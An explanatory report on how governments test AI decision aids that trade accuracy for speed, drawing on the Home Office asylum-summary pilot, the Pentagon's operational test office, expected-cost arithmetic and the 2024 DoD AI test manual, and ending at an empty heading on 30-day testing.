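# How government tests judge AI decision aids that trade accuracy for speed

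## What a test regime is and what it can measure in a decision aid

A decision aid is software that gives a person a recommendation, ranking, alert or summary to use in a decision that the person still makes. Armed forces use such aids to draft plans and pick out targets, and civil agencies use them to sort cases and condense files. Many now run on AI, and agencies often adopt them because they save time. They also make mistakes, so a government judging whether an aid is worth having must weigh the time it saves against the errors it introduces. A test regime is the set of rules for doing this. The rules specify who tests the aid, under what conditions and against what standard, and who may read the results.

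The British Home Office, which decides asylum claims, ran one such test in 2024. It tried a tool that uses a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) to summarize the interview transcripts its officials work from, which can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials given the summaries took an average of 23 minutes less to review a transcript than a comparison group, a saving of 32 percent. These figures imply that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Technical specialists checked every summary before any official saw it and judged 9 percent inaccurate or incomplete.

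The specialists then took the faulty summaries out of the pilot, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The 23-minute saving is based on times that officials logged themselves while working from summaries the specialists had already checked, and it does not count the specialists' work. If the department dropped the check, roughly one summary in eleven would reach an official with a fault in it. Reviewers who sampled the finished decisions upheld a similar share from both groups, which is somewhat reassuring, but that comparison also left out the cases with faulty summaries. The evaluation does not break the faults down by seriousness. The government later said in a ministerial answer, reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, that it had not yet rolled the tool out.

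### Developmental and operational tests

The US Department of Defense uses two main kinds of test for equipment. A developmental test shows whether a system meets its technical specification. An operational test shows whether the system helps typical users do their job in realistic conditions. Contractors and the government both run developmental tests, but only the government runs operational ones, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

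The Javelin anti-tank missile shows why passing a developmental test may not be enough. By the mid-1990s the Army had made more than 50 design changes to the missile since its first operational test, and it argued that success in technical tests was enough to show the new version was fit for combat. The Pentagon's operational testing overseers disagreed and required soldiers to carry the missiles a representative distance before firing them. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) reports that missiles soldiers had carried then failed to leave the launch tube because of a design fault in the wiring harness of a restraining pin. The Army redesigned the part. A summariser that scores well on clean transcripts in a laboratory could fail similarly when an official at the end of a long shift uses it on a badly interpreted interview.

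Test results also depend on who uses the system. When the Air Force tested a radar upgrade for its AWACS surveillance aircraft, the overseers insisted on a cross section of ordinary crew members and excluded people who had flown on the developmental flights. Someone who has spent months with a system learns to work around its quirks, so a test with experts would make it look better than it would be for ordinary crews.

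An aircraft passes developmental tests, moves on to operational ones, and goes back if it fails. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, concluded that this two-stage procedure fails for AI software. Developers retrain AI models as conditions change, and a deployed model will encounter situations that its training data did not contain, so a test result for one version may not hold for the next. The study therefore calls for testing throughout a system's life. Testers still have to check separately whether the software meets its specification and whether it helps its users.

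### The operational test office

The overseers in the Javelin and AWACS cases worked for the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983. Congress had heard that the officials responsible for buying weapons also oversaw their tests, and that poor systems were reaching the troops as a result.

Conahan (1983), in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, gave senators considering the bill several examples on behalf of GAO. In 1982 the Navy's own test force found faults in the F/A-18 fighter's attack role, including inadequate range, and recommended against approving the aircraft for service. That December the Navy recommended full production anyway because it believed it had fixed the problems or soon would. The data sheet the Pentagon sent to Congress left out the range limitation. In another case, the Air Force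 approved new avionics for the B-52 bomber for production in July 1979 but didn't begin operational testing until June 1980. Conahan attributed such decisions to enormous pressure to proceed with production, whatever the risks.

Congress gave oversight of operational testing to an official outside the buying organisations. The President appoints the director and the Senate confirms the appointment, according to DOT&E's own account of its role. The armed services still carry out the tests, but the director's office approves their plans, observes the tests, analyses the data, and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and what it showed. The office cannot block a weapon that performs badly. Service officials have long complained that it demands tests that cost too much and take too long, and in 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that it was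 hindering faster procurement. GAO examined 13 weapon programmes in 1997 and largely sided with the office, finding that its oversight had made tests more realistic and thorough. Staff cuts ordered by the Secretary of Defense in 2025 have since removed much of the office's capacity, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

In its reports, the office mainly judges whether a system is "effective" and whether it is "suitable". A system is effective if typical users can accomplish their mission with it in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the current rulebook, which has a companion manual for AI, defines operational effectiveness as a property of "the unit equipped with the system", so the people and the equipment pass or fail together. A system is suitable if the unit can keep it working satisfactorily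 in the field, which includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training and the design of the controls. A planning aid that produced good plans but needed an engineer from the manufacturer beside every user might be effective but would probably not be suitable.

Many systems do not earn a full pass. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E rated 4 of 11 systems effective and 3 of 13 suitable, counting only those it could assess. Over the previous nine years, which covered more than 150 systems, it rated 53 percent fully effective and 48 percent fully suitable. The 2025 numbers are too small to show a trend.

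### Who tests civil aids

No single office does this job for civil decision aids. Some bodies measure technology. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs comparative tests of face recognition software but leaves others to decide whether a police force should buy any of it.

Regulators decide whether a company may sell a product, usually based on evidence the company supplies. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared Annalise Enterprise, software that helps hospitals decide which scans need attention first, after finding it "substantially equivalent" to an existing kind of device.

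Government departments often evaluate their own pilots, as the Home Office did. It chose the participating offices based on availability and wrote up the results itself, although it agreed its methods with the Cabinet Office. Its role was closer to the Navy's in 1982 than to the operational test office's, because the organisation that hopes to use the tool also reports on it. This isn't evidence that the Home Office slanted its findings, and it did publish the 9 percent figure.

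### Speed

"Faster" can refer to at least three spans of time. The shortest is the machine's response time, from receiving a request or file to producing an output. Innolitics, a company that keeps a database of FDA filings, lists an average of 43 seconds for one aid that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Testers can easily measure response time in a developmental test because no user needs to be present.

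A second measure is the time until a person decides, which includes reading the output, checking it and perhaps arguing about it with a colleague. Innolitics reports that the company behind another brain-scan aid measured part of this by comparing the time until the software notified a specialist with the time under ordinary care, though the specialist still had to look at the scan.

The time that matters most to a patient or an asylum seeker runs until the treatment is given or the claim is settled. The Home Office's 23 minutes are a saving in staff time on only one step of a case. If the whole case took ten hours of work, to pick an illustrative figure, the saving would be less than 4 percent. Mistakes can also prolong the wait, for example when a tribunal sends a decision back. And an output that arrives quickly may take a long time to use. The Home Office's summaries did not show where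 in the transcript each point came from, and some officials said the summaries saved little time for that reason.

### Accuracy

To mark an aid's output right or wrong, a tester needs an answer to compare it with, called the ground truth. It may come from a later event or a laboratory result, but often it is the judgement of experts. In the asylum pilot, the specialists' reading of each transcript served as the ground truth for the summaries. The decisions had no equally direct ground truth. Reviewers could say whether an official had decided a case properly, but this did not establish whether the claimant would have been in danger at home.

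Even with a firm ground truth, accuracy has several meanings. In an invented example, an agency has 1,000 case files, 100 of them truly urgent, and an aid that flags the files it rates as urgent.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid flags the file | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Aid does not flag it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The aid is right about 80 urgent files and 860 ordinary ones, or 94 percent of the 1,000 files. That is only 4 percentage points better than an aid that never flags anything, which would be right about all 900 ordinary files but find none of the urgent ones.

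Two other measures show the difference. Precision is the share of flagged files that are truly urgent, here 80 out of 120, or 67 percent. Recall, which medical testers call "sensitivity", is the share of truly urgent files that the aid flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Low precision wastes the time of the people who follow up the flags, and low recall leaves urgent files unflagged. Developers can usually improve one at the expense of the other by making the aid flag more or fewer files, so a test result that includes only one of them is incomplete.

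Precision also depends on how common urgent files are. If the same aid, with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms among ordinary files, were used in an office where only 10 files in 1,000 are urgent, it would flag 8 of them along with about 44 ordinary ones. Its precision would drop from 67 percent to about 15 percent. This is a good reason for a test to include a realistic mix of cases as well as realistic users.

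All these figures describe the aid on its own. But the person and the aid together, the human-machine team, make the decision, and the team may do better or worse than the aid alone. A careful official will catch some of the aid's errors. Another may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should have led one to reject it. The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing officials, none of whom thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. Interviews are a weak way to detect over-reliance, because people who rely too much on a machine may well not notice. A stronger test would be to slip in some summaries with known faults and count how many the officials catch.

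### Error severity

None of the measures so far distinguishes a trivial mistake from a disastrous one. Error severity is how much harm a mistake does.

Two summarising tools could each produce 9 faulty summaries in every 100, making both 91 percent accurate, but do very different amounts of harm. The first might misspell a town's name in 8 summaries and leave out the claimant's account of torture in 1, while the second misspells a town's name in 1 and leaves out the account of torture in 8. If a tester counts a misspelling as 1 unit of harm and the omission as 100, the first tool does 108 units of harm per 100 cases and the second does 801. The weights are a matter of judgement, and people will disagree about them, but a tester who reports only the error rate in effect gives every mistake the same weight.

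The severity of an error also depends on how likely someone is to notice it. A garbled sentence may prompt readers to check the transcript, but nothing on the page shows them that a paragraph is missing. The Home Office combined inaccurate and incomplete summaries into a single figure, so readers cannot tell how many were incomplete.

What people use an aid for matters just as much. The National Academies give the example of an AI model that mislabels an object in an image because its training data included no such object. The error would be a nuisance in a photo archive, but it could also feed into a decision about what to attack. A developmental test can count wrong labels, but learning their consequences requires watching people use the system for its real purpose.

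Weapons testers have sometimes recorded the worst mistakes separately. When the Army tested its new Longbow Apache helicopter in the 1990s, the operational test office insisted that a company flying the older model take part in the same exercises. GAO reports 300 instances of lethality for the new helicopter and 75 for the old one. The testers separately counted instances of fratricide, the killing of one's own side, and recorded 34 for the old model and none for the new one.

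## When a faster but less accurate aid is the better one

A tester who knows how long an aid takes, how often it is wrong and how much harm its errors do can combine the three into a single figure, the expected cost of a case. The method comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. For each kind of error, the tester multiplies the probability of the error by the harm it does, then adds up the results and the cost of the time:

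*Expected cost per case = cost of time + (probability of error 1 × harm of error 1) + (probability of error 2 × harm of error 2) + …*

A faster but less accurate aid is the better choice when the benefit of the time it saves outweighs the increase in expected harm from errors.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an office has 1,000 cases to process and counts both work and errors in hours of staff time. Aid A takes 10 minutes a case and makes 50 minor errors, which each take an hour to correct. Aid B takes 2 minutes a case and makes 80 errors. The table gives the total hours for all 1,000 cases, first if all of B's errors are minor and then if five of them count as 100 hours each.

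| | Aid A | Aid B, all errors minor | Aid B, five errors serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 167 | 33 | 33 |
| Minor errors | 50 | 80 | 75 |
| Serious errors | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 217 | 113 | 608 |

If all of B's errors are minor, it costs about half as much as A, even though it is wrong more often. If five are serious, it costs nearly three times as much. B's speed and error rate are the same in both cases, so an office that saw only those two figures could not tell which aid to buy.

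B saves 133 hours of working time but loses 25 of them to its 25 extra minor errors. That leaves 108 hours, so B breaks even with A if each of its five serious errors does about 22 hours of harm. If each did 100 hours of harm, B would still come out slightly ahead of A with one serious error in 1,000 cases, but about 95 hours behind with two.

Errors this rare are hard to find in a test. A few dozen timed cases will show that one aid takes about 2 minutes and the other about 10. But if B makes a serious error in 5 cases out of 1,000, a test of 100 cases has a 61 percent chance of containing none. The tester would need about 600 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

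The same arithmetic applies to the Home Office's asylum summaries, which saved officials 23 minutes per transcript and contained faults in 9 percent of cases. If the department stopped checking the summaries before using them, the tool would still save time as long as the average faulty summary took less than about 256 minutes to correct. The true figure is somewhat higher, because officials who read the whole transcript also make mistakes. A misspelled town name takes far less time than that to correct, while a wrongly refused claim that goes to a tribunal probably takes far more. Whether the unchecked tool would be worth using therefore depends on how many of the faults are serious, which the department did not publish.

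Someone also has to decide how much saved time is worth. If a person is waiting for each decision, and the office values an hour saved at four hours of staff time, B becomes the better aid again even with its five serious errors. Where cases queue, as in medical triage, a minute saved on one case also shortens the wait for those behind it. But saved time is worth little if officials have nothing useful to do with it.

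Counting only staff time can also hide who is harmed. The office saves time, but an asylum seeker bears most of the harm of a wrong refusal, and that harm appears in the table only if the tester includes it. Some people would also object to weighing the gravest errors against saved time at all. A commander might refuse to accept one more death from friendly fire to save any number of hours. For errors like that, the tester can set a limit and compare only the aids that stay within it.

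### The speed-accuracy curve

The example treats each aid's speed and accuracy as fixed. In practice, a user can often make fewer mistakes by taking longer, or a developer can make the software do so. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews more than a century of psychological research on this trade-off in people. In 1911, Henmon asked people which of two slightly different lines was longer and found an orderly relationship between how long they took and how often they were right.

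The leading explanation for why faster answers tend to be less accurate is that people gather evidence gradually and answer once it passes a threshold. With a low threshold they answer sooner, but a few misleading pieces of evidence are more likely to lead them to the wrong answer. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a mathematical version of this procedure. An inspector deciding whether to reject a batch of goods can examine items one by one and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough to keep errors within the rate the factory will accept. This can take far fewer items than a fixed-size sample.

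As a reviewer spends more time on a case, accuracy briefly stays at the level of guessing, then climbs steeply and finally levels off. The reviewer should stop when another minute would reduce the expected harm from errors by less than that minute is worth. Suppose that a reviewer starts with a 50 percent error rate, can never get below 2 percent, and halves the remaining gap between the two about every 1.4 minutes. If an error is as harmful as losing one hour, the reviewer should stop after a little over 5 minutes, when the error rate is about 5 percent. If it is as harmful as losing ten hours, the reviewer should stop after about 10 minutes, when the error rate is 2.3 percent. Errors that are ten times as harmful justify less than twice as much time, because the later minutes prevent so few of them.

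The best stopping point also depends on how soon the next case arrives. Heitz describes experiments in which people try to get as many right answers as possible in a given time. They do best by answering quickly and accepting more mistakes when the next problem appears at once, but they do better to take their time when they have to wait for it anyway.

The curve gives reason to distrust tests that try each aid at only one speed. In an experiment by Heitz and Engle, people had to name the middle letter of a string such as HHSHH within time limits that ranged from 200 to 700 milliseconds. People with good and poor working memory did about equally badly when they answered very fast and about equally well when they had long enough. In between, those with good working memory improved faster. Tests at only very short or very long limits would have missed this difference. Two decision aids could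 differ in the same way, so it makes sense to test each one, with its users, at several time limits.

### What a hard deadline changes

The calculation so far assumes that every minute of delay does the same harm. Standage, Wang and colleagues point out in *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off* (2015) that an accurate decision is no use if it takes too long. Under a hard deadline, the harm from delay jumps when the limit passes, so the tester's sum must also include the probability of missing the deadline times the harm of missing it.

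If the office in the example had to decide every case within 5 minutes, Aid A would be too slow to use, even though it is right 95 percent of the time. Aid B, which is right 92 percent of the time, would be the only choice unless its serious errors were worse than having no decision. With a 30-minute limit, both aids would finish in time, and Aid B's only advantage would be the staff time it saved. Average times can mislead, because an aid that takes 4 minutes on average may still miss a 5-minute deadline on many of the harder cases.

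Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, tested this with language models that traded shares in a simulated market and played the video game *Street Fighter*, with no person making the final decision. The researchers used models of different sizes from the same family and stored some of the models' numbers less precisely, which made them faster but worse.

In both the game and the trading test, the best version was neither the fastest nor the most precise. In the game, the best model listed responded in 195 milliseconds. A smaller one responded in 142 milliseconds but played much worse. The game takes about 200 milliseconds to carry out each move, so responding any faster brought no benefit. In the trading test, the most profitable version took 713 milliseconds and made 26.5 percent in a day. A more precise version of the same model took 1,302 milliseconds and made 17.2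 percent. A smaller model took 386 milliseconds but lost 7.25 percent because it made bad trades.

The exact profits mean little, because the simulation used one day's prices for two shares and the researchers wrote the rule that made prices worse for slow traders. They published response times and overall results, but no count of mistakes by seriousness. That omission matters less in trading than elsewhere, because a trader's profit already includes the cost of each bad trade, whereas a government office rarely has a single figure that reflects the harm from its mistakes.

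### How measuring speed could crowd out the rest

People adjust their speed and accuracy to the way they are scored. Heitz describes an experiment by Fitts, who gave people points for quick, correct answers. In one version, Fitts took away half a point for a correct answer that came too late and only a tenth of a point for a quick wrong one. In the other, he reversed the penalties. Participants favored speed in the first version and accuracy in the second, even without spoken instructions.

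Fitts scored both speed and accuracy. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In their example, a homeowner who hires a builder can see whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail. The builder has limited attention to divide between the two, and a minute spent on either is equally tiring. The homeowner has to decide whether to pay a bonus for finishing on time.

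In their model, any bonus for finishing on time makes the builder work only towards that, because attention to detail is just as tiring and earns nothing. They assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to the homeowner. On a fixed wage, the builder will still do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how to divide it, so the homeowner can ask for both punctuality and attention to detail. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the homeowner cares about lateness and can measure it.

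This extreme result depends on the two kinds of effort competing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that if doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can improve both. For example, a developer who reorganises a messy case database might make an aid both faster and more accurate.

The developer of a decision aid has an incentive to favor speed over accuracy if the contract rewards fast responses and nobody counts the facts the aid leaves out. An official has the same incentive if their manager tracks only the number of cases closed each day. Testers may face a similar choice if their superiors want to know how much time the aid saves and there are too few staff to look for serious errors as well.

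The speed figure may also stop reflecting how long officials wait. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. If a contract rewards short response times, a developer could have the aid display a first sentence immediately while it works on the rest. The measured time would fall, but the official would wait just as long for a usable answer. This differs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, in which the builder finishes on time but the unmeasured work suffers.

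### Evidence from factories, hospitals and regulators

Researchers have looked for this effect outside AI, with mixed results. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran an experiment with 126 workers at five factories in China. They offered a bonus for producing more, worth about 40 percent of base pay, and hired inspectors to secretly check the quality of each item. Output rose by 16.2 percent and the defect rate rose by 72.4 percent. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, the defect rate nearly doubled. Workers who were already paid by output produced only slightly more, and their defect rate showed no statistically significant rise. The study does not show how bad the defects were.

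Whether managers could see the quality of the work seems to have mattered. Hong and colleagues note that in an earlier study at one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could see it, a similar bonus did not lead workers to sacrifice quality. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, tried several ways to hurry the referees who review papers for an economics journal, including payments and social pressure, and found little or no effect on the quality of the reports. Hong and colleagues add that paying referees to meet a deadline made their anonymous comments to authors slightly shorter but did not affect the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were.

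The US Food and Drug Administration's decisions on new drugs provide a closer comparison. Under a 1992 law, the agency had to meet deadlines for reviewing new drugs or risk losing fees that paid for its staff. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals then clustered just before the deadlines. For high-priority drugs, which had a six-month limit, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times that in the fourth.

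They also compared 337 drugs by when the agency approved them. Drugs that it approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a prominent "black-box" safety warning, and 6.9 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. The researchers argue that an agency under pressure has reason to favour speed because a missed deadline is obvious at once, while the harm from a poor decision may take years to emerge.

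Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute these results in *Time Enough for Safety*, objecting that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations and that the data contained clear errors. Carpenter had already corrected an earlier study of the same question after the FDA pointed out mistakes, although he stood by its conclusion, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Drugs that take reviewers up to the deadline may also be riskier to begin with. The pile-up of approvals just before deadlines is good evidence that deadlines changed when the agency decided, but the evidence that they made its decisions worse is weaker.

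Even if the deadlines did reduce quality, that alone would not show they were a mistake. Patients benefit from getting an effective drug sooner, and the expected-cost calculation has to include that benefit. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the deadlines could do more good than harm.

The government gave English emergency departments strong incentives to treat people within four hours, and this seems to have helped patients. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) found that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department and that mortality fell by 14 percent. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment and admitted more people, which shifted some of the burden to other parts of the hospital.

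### Making accuracy a condition

One reply to the worry about crowding out is that a speed measure does no harm if the agency first rejects any aid that makes too many errors, or too many serious ones, and then picks the fastest of the rest. In the earlier example, a limit of one serious error per 1,000 cases would rule out the version of Aid B that makes five.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's example lends this some support. They note that bonuses or penalties for finishing on time are common in commercial construction but rare in home remodelling. They attribute the difference to commercial buildings being more standardised, which lets buyers specify and check the quality of the work. This makes rewarding speed much less risky.

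But the conditions only work if testers can check them, and checking for rare errors takes many cases. To be 95 percent confident that an aid makes fewer than one serious error per 1,000 cases, a tester would need about 3,000 representative cases in a row without one. Testers would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as serious, as weapons testers do when they sort failures into severity classes. A pass mark based on 100 cases would let many dangerous aids through, even if it looked strict.

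A pass mark also gives developers no reason to do better than the minimum. Suppose the agency allows up to 100 minor errors per 1,000 cases, and a third aid, C, takes 1 minute a case and makes exactly 100. C passes and is faster than B. But once its errors are counted, C takes about 117 hours in all, compared with 113 for B when all of B's errors are minor. The agency would choose the worse aid because the 20 errors that B avoids don't count under its rule. It could fix this by comparing the total times of the aids that pass, but it would then have to measure their errors rather than just check them against a limit.

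Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and those that are hard to measure to another. A test programme could protect the search for serious errors in the same way, by having one team time the aid and another look for the errors without being judged on how quickly it finishes.

### What would count as evidence of crowding out

If many test reports included a figure for time saved but nothing about the severity of errors, that alone would not show that measuring speed had caused testers to neglect severity. Timing an aid is easy and serious errors are rare, so a small test would often yield only a time figure even if nobody had set a speed target. Military testers may also keep their findings about errors secret.

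Better evidence would come from what happened after an agency introduced a speed target. If the agency then cut back its error checks, or if hidden inspections found more serious errors, while similar offices without a target saw no such change, crowding out would be a likely explanation. It would be even more likely if the damage were concentrated in work that managers inspected only lightly and could not trace to the person who did it, as in the Chinese factories. A cluster of decisions just before a time limit would show that the target had changed people's behaviour, but researchers would still need to compare the quality of those decisions with that of similar cases decided earlier. If an agency had graded errors by severity but published only its timings, speed would at least have displaced severity in its public reporting.

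The claim would be weaker if agencies under pressure to work faster still reported errors by seriousness, or if serious errors did not rise after a speed target took effect. It would also be weaker if offices with no speed target were just as unlikely to measure severity. The better explanation would then be that severity is hard to measure, and dropping the speed measure would not fix that.

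## What the written test rules require

If speed targets can lead testers to neglect errors, one safeguard is to require them to measure errors. The US Department of Defense has a rule for AI that requires testers to examine speed, accuracy and the consequences of errors, but it does not cover assistants, the decision aids built on generative language models that take open-ended requests. In January 2026 the department's leaders also began setting targets for how quickly new models reach the troops. Civil and allied rules give more weight to possible harm and little to speed.

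### The Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI

The Department of Defense's operational test office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* in December 2024 as a companion to its general rulebook. It covers AI systems that the department buys through its acquisition system, which would include software that picks out vehicles in drone images.

The rules define "accuracy" in two ways. In the glossary, an AI model's accuracy is the percentage of its predictions or classifications that are correct on a particular dataset. In the instructions for operational tests, accuracy is how often the whole system correctly performs its assigned tasks. Testers who measure both would notice if, for example, an image model labeled 95 percent of pictures correctly in a laboratory but the crew using it found the right vehicle much less often because the labels were hard to read on a small screen.

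The manual also requires each test strategy to include precision and recall, because percentage correct can make an aid look better than it is when what it is meant to detect is rare.

Besides accuracy, the instructions list how often the system performs tasks nobody intended, its response time, and its workload. Workload here means how much work the system can handle, although human factors specialists generally use the word for the demands on a person. For the drone software, testers might record the share of vehicles it identifies correctly, any alerts it was not supposed to send, the seconds between an image arriving and a flag appearing, and the number of images it can process in an hour.

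Response time leaves out the time an analyst needs to check the flag and the time until a commander acts on it. Testers may still capture these when they judge whether the unit accomplished its mission, but the manual does not list either as a separate measure.

The requirement on severity is broader and vaguer. Testers must evaluate the "consequences from potential system errors, deficiencies, and vulnerabilities". They must also consider system safety, including mistakes that could cause unnecessary harm, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent a bad outcome. Users' ability to react matters a great deal for decision aids, because an error that a user catches may do no harm. A test team could assess this ability by planting known faults, though the manual does not prescribe a method.

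### Test data that developers cannot see

The manual is most specific about data. It separates four sets of examples, which developers and testers use at different stages.

| Dataset | Who has it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | Teaching the model |
| Validation | Developers | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings |
| Test | Developers and testers | Assessing the trained model |
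| Independent test | Testers only | Assessing the model in realistic operating conditions |

The independent set must share no examples with the other three, and testers must withhold it from the developers. Otherwise a developer could keep adjusting a model until it passed, without making it better at new cases. If an aid scored 95 percent on the shared test set and 80 percent on the independent one, the gap would suggest that the developer had fitted the aid to the shared examples, or that real operations differ from the conditions those examples came from.

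The independent set must also resemble real operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike those in the training data. The Department of Defense expects testers to expand it over time. They can then run it again whenever the developer changes the model.

Even a large realistic sample may contain very few cases in which a mistake would be disastrous. The manual therefore requires test strategies to include simulation of "infrequent and dangerous conditions". Testers can simulate many such cases, but the reliability of the results depends on the quality of the simulation.

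### What the manual leaves out

The manual contains no rule for weighing speed, accuracy and error severity against each other. Testers following it for Aids A and B in the previous section would record how fast and how accurate each aid was and describe what B's serious errors could cause. But the manual gives them no way to decide which aid was better, or how many serious errors would be too many.

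There is a reasonable case for not setting a single rule for trading accuracy for speed, since a minute saved matters far more in missile warning than in forecasting demand for spare parts. The officials who write the requirements for each system set the performance it must reach. The department could still have required them to state, before the test, how much speed is worth and which errors would fail the system. The manual's closest requirement is that each test strategy explain how the team will tailor additional metrics to the mission.

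The AI manual also has no scale of severity. The Pentagon's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades mishaps by severity, but the manual does not require testers to grade an aid's errors this way. Testers could satisfy its rule on consequences either by writing a paragraph about what might go wrong or by counting trivial, serious and catastrophic errors separately. A buyer would need the separate counts to calculate the expected harm.

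Testers must assess risk to decide the scope of a test, so an aid that could contribute to a mistaken attack should be tested more thoroughly than one that sorts maintenance requests. This focuses testing where errors could do the most harm, but it does not ensure that the final report includes how much harm they did.

### Why assistants fall outside it

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labeled with the right answer. It does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The operational test office planned to update it once test procedures for these had matured. In July 2026, the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still listed it with its original date and no recorded changes.

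Test plans must account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected behaviour. The examples include "hallucinations", which the glossary defines as nonsensical content or content unfaithful to its source. Their inclusion is slightly odd because they are a well-known fault of generative AI, which the manual excludes.

The exclusion removes only the AI-specific procedures. The department's general rulebook still applies to systems bought through the acquisition system, so testers can still judge whether a unit equipped with an assistant is effective. But they have to decide for themselves what counts as an error, which is harder than it is for image labels. A 500-word intelligence summary could contain 20 correct statements, 1 wrong date and no mention of the most important report. "Percentage correct" has no obvious meaning for such a summary, and a tester who marked only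 what was on the page would miss the omission.

Some of the manual's other methods would also be hard to carry over. It tells test organisations to seek access to the developer's training data and to the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A company selling a commercial language model may refuse to share either. Testers would then struggle to confirm that their independent questions did not overlap with the training data, although they could reduce the risk by writing new questions and keeping them secret.

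Researchers already knew about the measurement problem. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) examined how the department could build a common framework for testing AI. It concluded that generative AI would need further study of metrics, datasets, and ways to balance results from several tasks with "possibly competing objectives". Speed and accuracy can compete in this way.

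### The guides that go with it

The Department of Defense's research and engineering office has separate guidance for developmental testers, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Test teams are not required to follow it.

The guidebook holds that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, a small change in the input can alter the result, the inner workings of some models are obscure, and developers change the systems quickly. Testers therefore cannot safely generalise from one test, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single accuracy figure.

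The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, so that they can keep measuring the model as it changes and check that each requirement is testable. It also recommends formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically instead of relying only on trials. A formal proof might show that a planning aid never assigns one aircraft to two places at once, but not that its plan is good, because that depends on what the enemy does.

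Like the manual, the guidebook leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions. The Department of Defense's companion *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers systems that remove or greatly reduce the role of human operators, so it is less relevant to aids that advise a person.

A third set of guidance comes from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which announced four frameworks in May 2024 (CDAO, 2024). They cover tests of the model, how people work with it, its integration into a larger system, and its use in operations. The fourth deals with operational testing, as the manual does, but the manual sets procedures for the department to follow. The CDAO presents the other three as lists of what to consider in a test strategy. A programme could consider everything on such a list and still choose measures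 that leave out the severity of errors.

### The January 2026 strategy

The rules so far cover an aid's performance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that deals mainly with how soon troops get the technology. His department, which now calls itself the Department of War, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth directed the CDAO to have vendors' latest models ready to deploy within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. It sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

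Several of the seven "pace-setting projects" involve decision aids of the kind that the manual excludes or may exclude. One, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial generative models. Another, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

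Project leaders must report every month on deployment speed and "operational cycle time". The CDAO must also measure how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions, and future funding is to depend mainly on these two measures. Other benchmarks cover "objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning that would interfere with truthful answers. The strategy includes no measure of accuracy or error severity.

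Whether errors count against a project could depend on how the CDAO defines mission impact. They would count if the definition included friendly-fire incidents or failed missions, but might not if it meant the number of plans produced or targets processed. Usage is a poor substitute for measuring errors, because people may use an aid heavily even when its mistakes are hard to spot.

These targets reward how quickly a department deploys an aid, whereas the speed in the manual is the aid's response time. A project team could improve its deployment figures by choosing a slow, accurate aid that is quick to install, or by shortening the test of any aid. Shortening tests is more worrying, and it is the kind of neglect that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. The strategy is evidence that the incentive exists, but not that testers have responded to it.

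### How much testing fits into 30 days

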